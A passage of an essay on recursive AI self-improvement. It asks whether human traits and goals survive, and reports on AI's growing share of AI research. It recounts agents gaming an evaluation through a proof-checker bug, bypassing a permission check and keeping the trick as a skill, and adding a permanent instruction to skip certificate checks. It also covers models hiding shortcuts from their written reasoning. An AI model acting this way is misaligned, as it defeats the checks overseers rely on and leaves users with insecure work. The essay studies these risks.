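Chess, however, is unusually easy to learn this way. The rules never change, so a computer can play millions of games quickly, and each game has a definite result. AlphaZero's engineers fixed what counted as success, so it could not learn to favor beautiful positions over winning ones. People had also invented the game and chosen it as the problem to work on. An AGI that improved itself at science or business would have to decide what to work on, and would often not know for years whether it had succeeded. AlphaZero does show what a self-taught system can arrive at, but because it started from random connections, it doesn't show whether a system that began with human limits would keep them.

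### Changing the design

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI systems might recursively improve themselves, and compare each with a way humans became more capable. A system could produce better designs, as genetic evolution did, or better data, as human culture does. Groups of systems could also divide work among specialists.

Changes to the design include new kinds of network, new learning methods and new chips. Genes change slowly, so people owe most of their recent progress to culture and cooperation, but an AI system has quick and detailed access to its own code. Structural constraints are the easiest to change this way. A system that inherited a small working memory could enlarge it, and one that tended to confuse two skills could represent them separately. A system could also change the learning-rate schedule that helps cause some sensitive periods. But it could not escape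 the trade-off between learning quickly and avoiding interference.

So far, people have decided which designs to try. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes this as a human limit that AI systems have inherited, since researchers can discover and explore only so many algorithms. In Yang's approach, language models propose research ideas and an automated system carries them out, so together they can search through more learning algorithms than people could try by hand.

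A system might change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. But the machine needs a complete description of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. Practical systems therefore have to test their changes, and a test may miss the loss of something it was not designed to measure.

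### Changing the data

A system can also improve without a new design by producing something that it or its successors can learn from, such as a proof, a tool or a set of notes. AlphaZero improved this way, and so do human cultures. But each new person has to learn their culture from the beginning, whereas a new AI model can absorb a huge store of earlier work in one training run. Improving this way mainly removes developmental constraints, because a successor could learn from a polished account of its predecessor's discoveries without repeating the failed attempts.

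Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeatedly training a model on its own output can stall its progress or even make it worse. AlphaZero avoids the problem because its search improves on the network's choices before the network learns from them. A language model could do something similar by reasoning for a long time about a problem and then training on the best answers.

Yang's thesis addresses two other limits. The first is that models learn very inefficiently from small, specialised collections of text. Yang uses a model to expand such a collection into a larger and more varied one, much as a student might turn a chapter into summaries and practice questions, and then trains on the result. The second is that the supply of human writing is finite. Yang shows that a model can improve its basic abilities by training on extra text it generates from a fixed amount of human writing,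 without help from a more polished model.

Models can also select training text. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Craw4LLM that predicts which web pages would be most useful for training. It achieved more than 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting only 21% of the pages. Dupoux and colleagues complained that engineers make such decisions for AI models, while children make them for themselves. Craw4LLM reduces that difference a little, though people still decided what "useful" meant.

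All of these methods start from human writing, so a system might keep human ideas even after it loses human limits. Genewein and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this possibility, which they call the abstraction barrier. They think a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it written before Newton, would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If today's models are similarly confined to human concepts, they may become much faster than people without thinking of anything fundamentally new.

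This would give step 4 some support, but the limit would come from the training material rather than from a human-like mind, and learning directly from experiments might remove it. AlphaZero found new chess ideas by learning from its own games. The mathematical proofs of October 2026 also contain new constructions, even though the models that produced them had learned from human mathematics. New concepts may be harder to develop in natural science, where they are useful only if they fit the physical world, and testing that takes time.

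### Dividing the work

Specialisation saves resources, which a group can use to support more members and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow all his own food, even with access to many books. They think specialisation may matter less for today's AI systems, whose "specialists" are usually copies of one general model with different instructions. Such groups gain more from working in parallel than from differences in skill.

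Cooperation can make a constraint unimportant without removing it. If each agent can track only four objects, ten agents can divide forty between them. Human organisations work around individual limits in the same way, but they need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others at a time. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AGI chief executive that could, almost literally, talk to every employee. A defender of step 4 might find that such a group as a whole lacked the human limits that each member still had.

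### Whether goals survive

Whatever route a system takes, it will keep the changes that score well on some evaluation. Genewein and colleagues think that designing good evaluations may be one of the main obstacles to self-improvement. They describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no effective way to stop the others.

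A trick like this does more damage if later versions inherit it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that both complete a task by bypassing a permission check. One keeps no record of what it did. The other saves the method as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses the skill again. A later model that trains on its work may learn to do the same. The process resembles evolution, with an evaluator selecting which variations survive.

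Gong and colleagues call a gradual change in a system's priorities "intent drift". For example, a research agent might come to prioritise getting publishable findings over checking them. Gong and colleagues caution that existing experiments do not establish such drift over many updates. Researchers have shown that narrow training can change a model's behaviour more broadly, and that some models behave differently when they appear to be under observation, but they did not track a model's priorities through a long series of changes it made to itself.

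A small risk at each step could still add up. If every update had an independent 1% chance of destroying some good trait, the chance that the trait survived n updates would be

0.99ⁿ

or about 90% after 10 updates, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. Real updates are not independent, and someone might notice the loss and repair it. But the calculation shows why a designer who wanted a trait to last would need to check for it repeatedly and not only at the start.

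There is direct evidence that bad habits can last. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of rewriting. Programs normally check a website's certificate to confirm that the site is real. When some tasks used certificates nobody had vouched for, the rewriting agent added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks without such certificates.

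So self-improvement can preserve things, as step 4 requires, but nothing in this process favours human traits. The bad instruction probably survived because skipping the check did not lower the agents' scores. A small working memory would lower them, so a self-improving system would tend to get rid of it. Human habits that don't affect scores, such as a fondness for round numbers, might last much longer. Kindness might or might not last, depending on whether the evaluation rewarded it, ignored it or penalised the time it took.

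Gong and colleagues cite research on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that do not visibly contain it. Successors might inherit human-like motives this way, but they might also inherit faults that nobody had noticed.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it because the models learned to write from people. This is one of the more useful things current AI systems have in common with us, because a model that plans to cheat on a test may write that down first.

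Training could make a model's written reasoning less reliable while leaving it just as readable. Suppose engineers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by taking them without writing about them. Its reasoning would look better in either case, so the engineers could not tell from the reasoning alone whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts.

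A self-improving system might apply the same pressure without anyone intending it, for example by keeping the versions of itself whose reasoning looked most acceptable. Its reasoning would still look human but would be less useful for predicting what the system would do.

### How much of the research AI does

People still take part in every round of AI development, so they can notice when a new model has lost something they value. How long this lasts depends on how much of the work they hand over to AI.

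In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

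Most of the important ideas have come from people. Infobae reports that the researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

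People at Anthropic may already be making fewer of the decisions. According to The Decoder, the company said that humans made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, and that Claude could handle the gradual work between major changes of approach. This does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's account, since a few human decisions could matter more than hundreds of routine ones. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, by itself after receiving rather vague instructions.

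Agents have done worse at open-ended research, where success is harder to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them because of poor data, and they left more than half of their AI model budget unspent. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the unspent budget and the failure to change course do not depend on their opinion.

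Despite these weaknesses, AI has sped up research that people direct. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version.

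A speed-up like this does not have to keep growing. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*). In the simplest model of such a loop, each gain leads to another that is r times as large, and the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

times the original gain, as long as r is below 1. If r would have to be five to ten times larger to reach 1, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop adds only 11% to 25% to any improvement that people make. METR's later findings suggest a stronger effect. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although the public version leaves out its analysis of bottlenecks too.

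Neither estimate covers what a self-improving system would keep, but the pace affects how likely people are to find out. Rodriguez points out that each faster round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.
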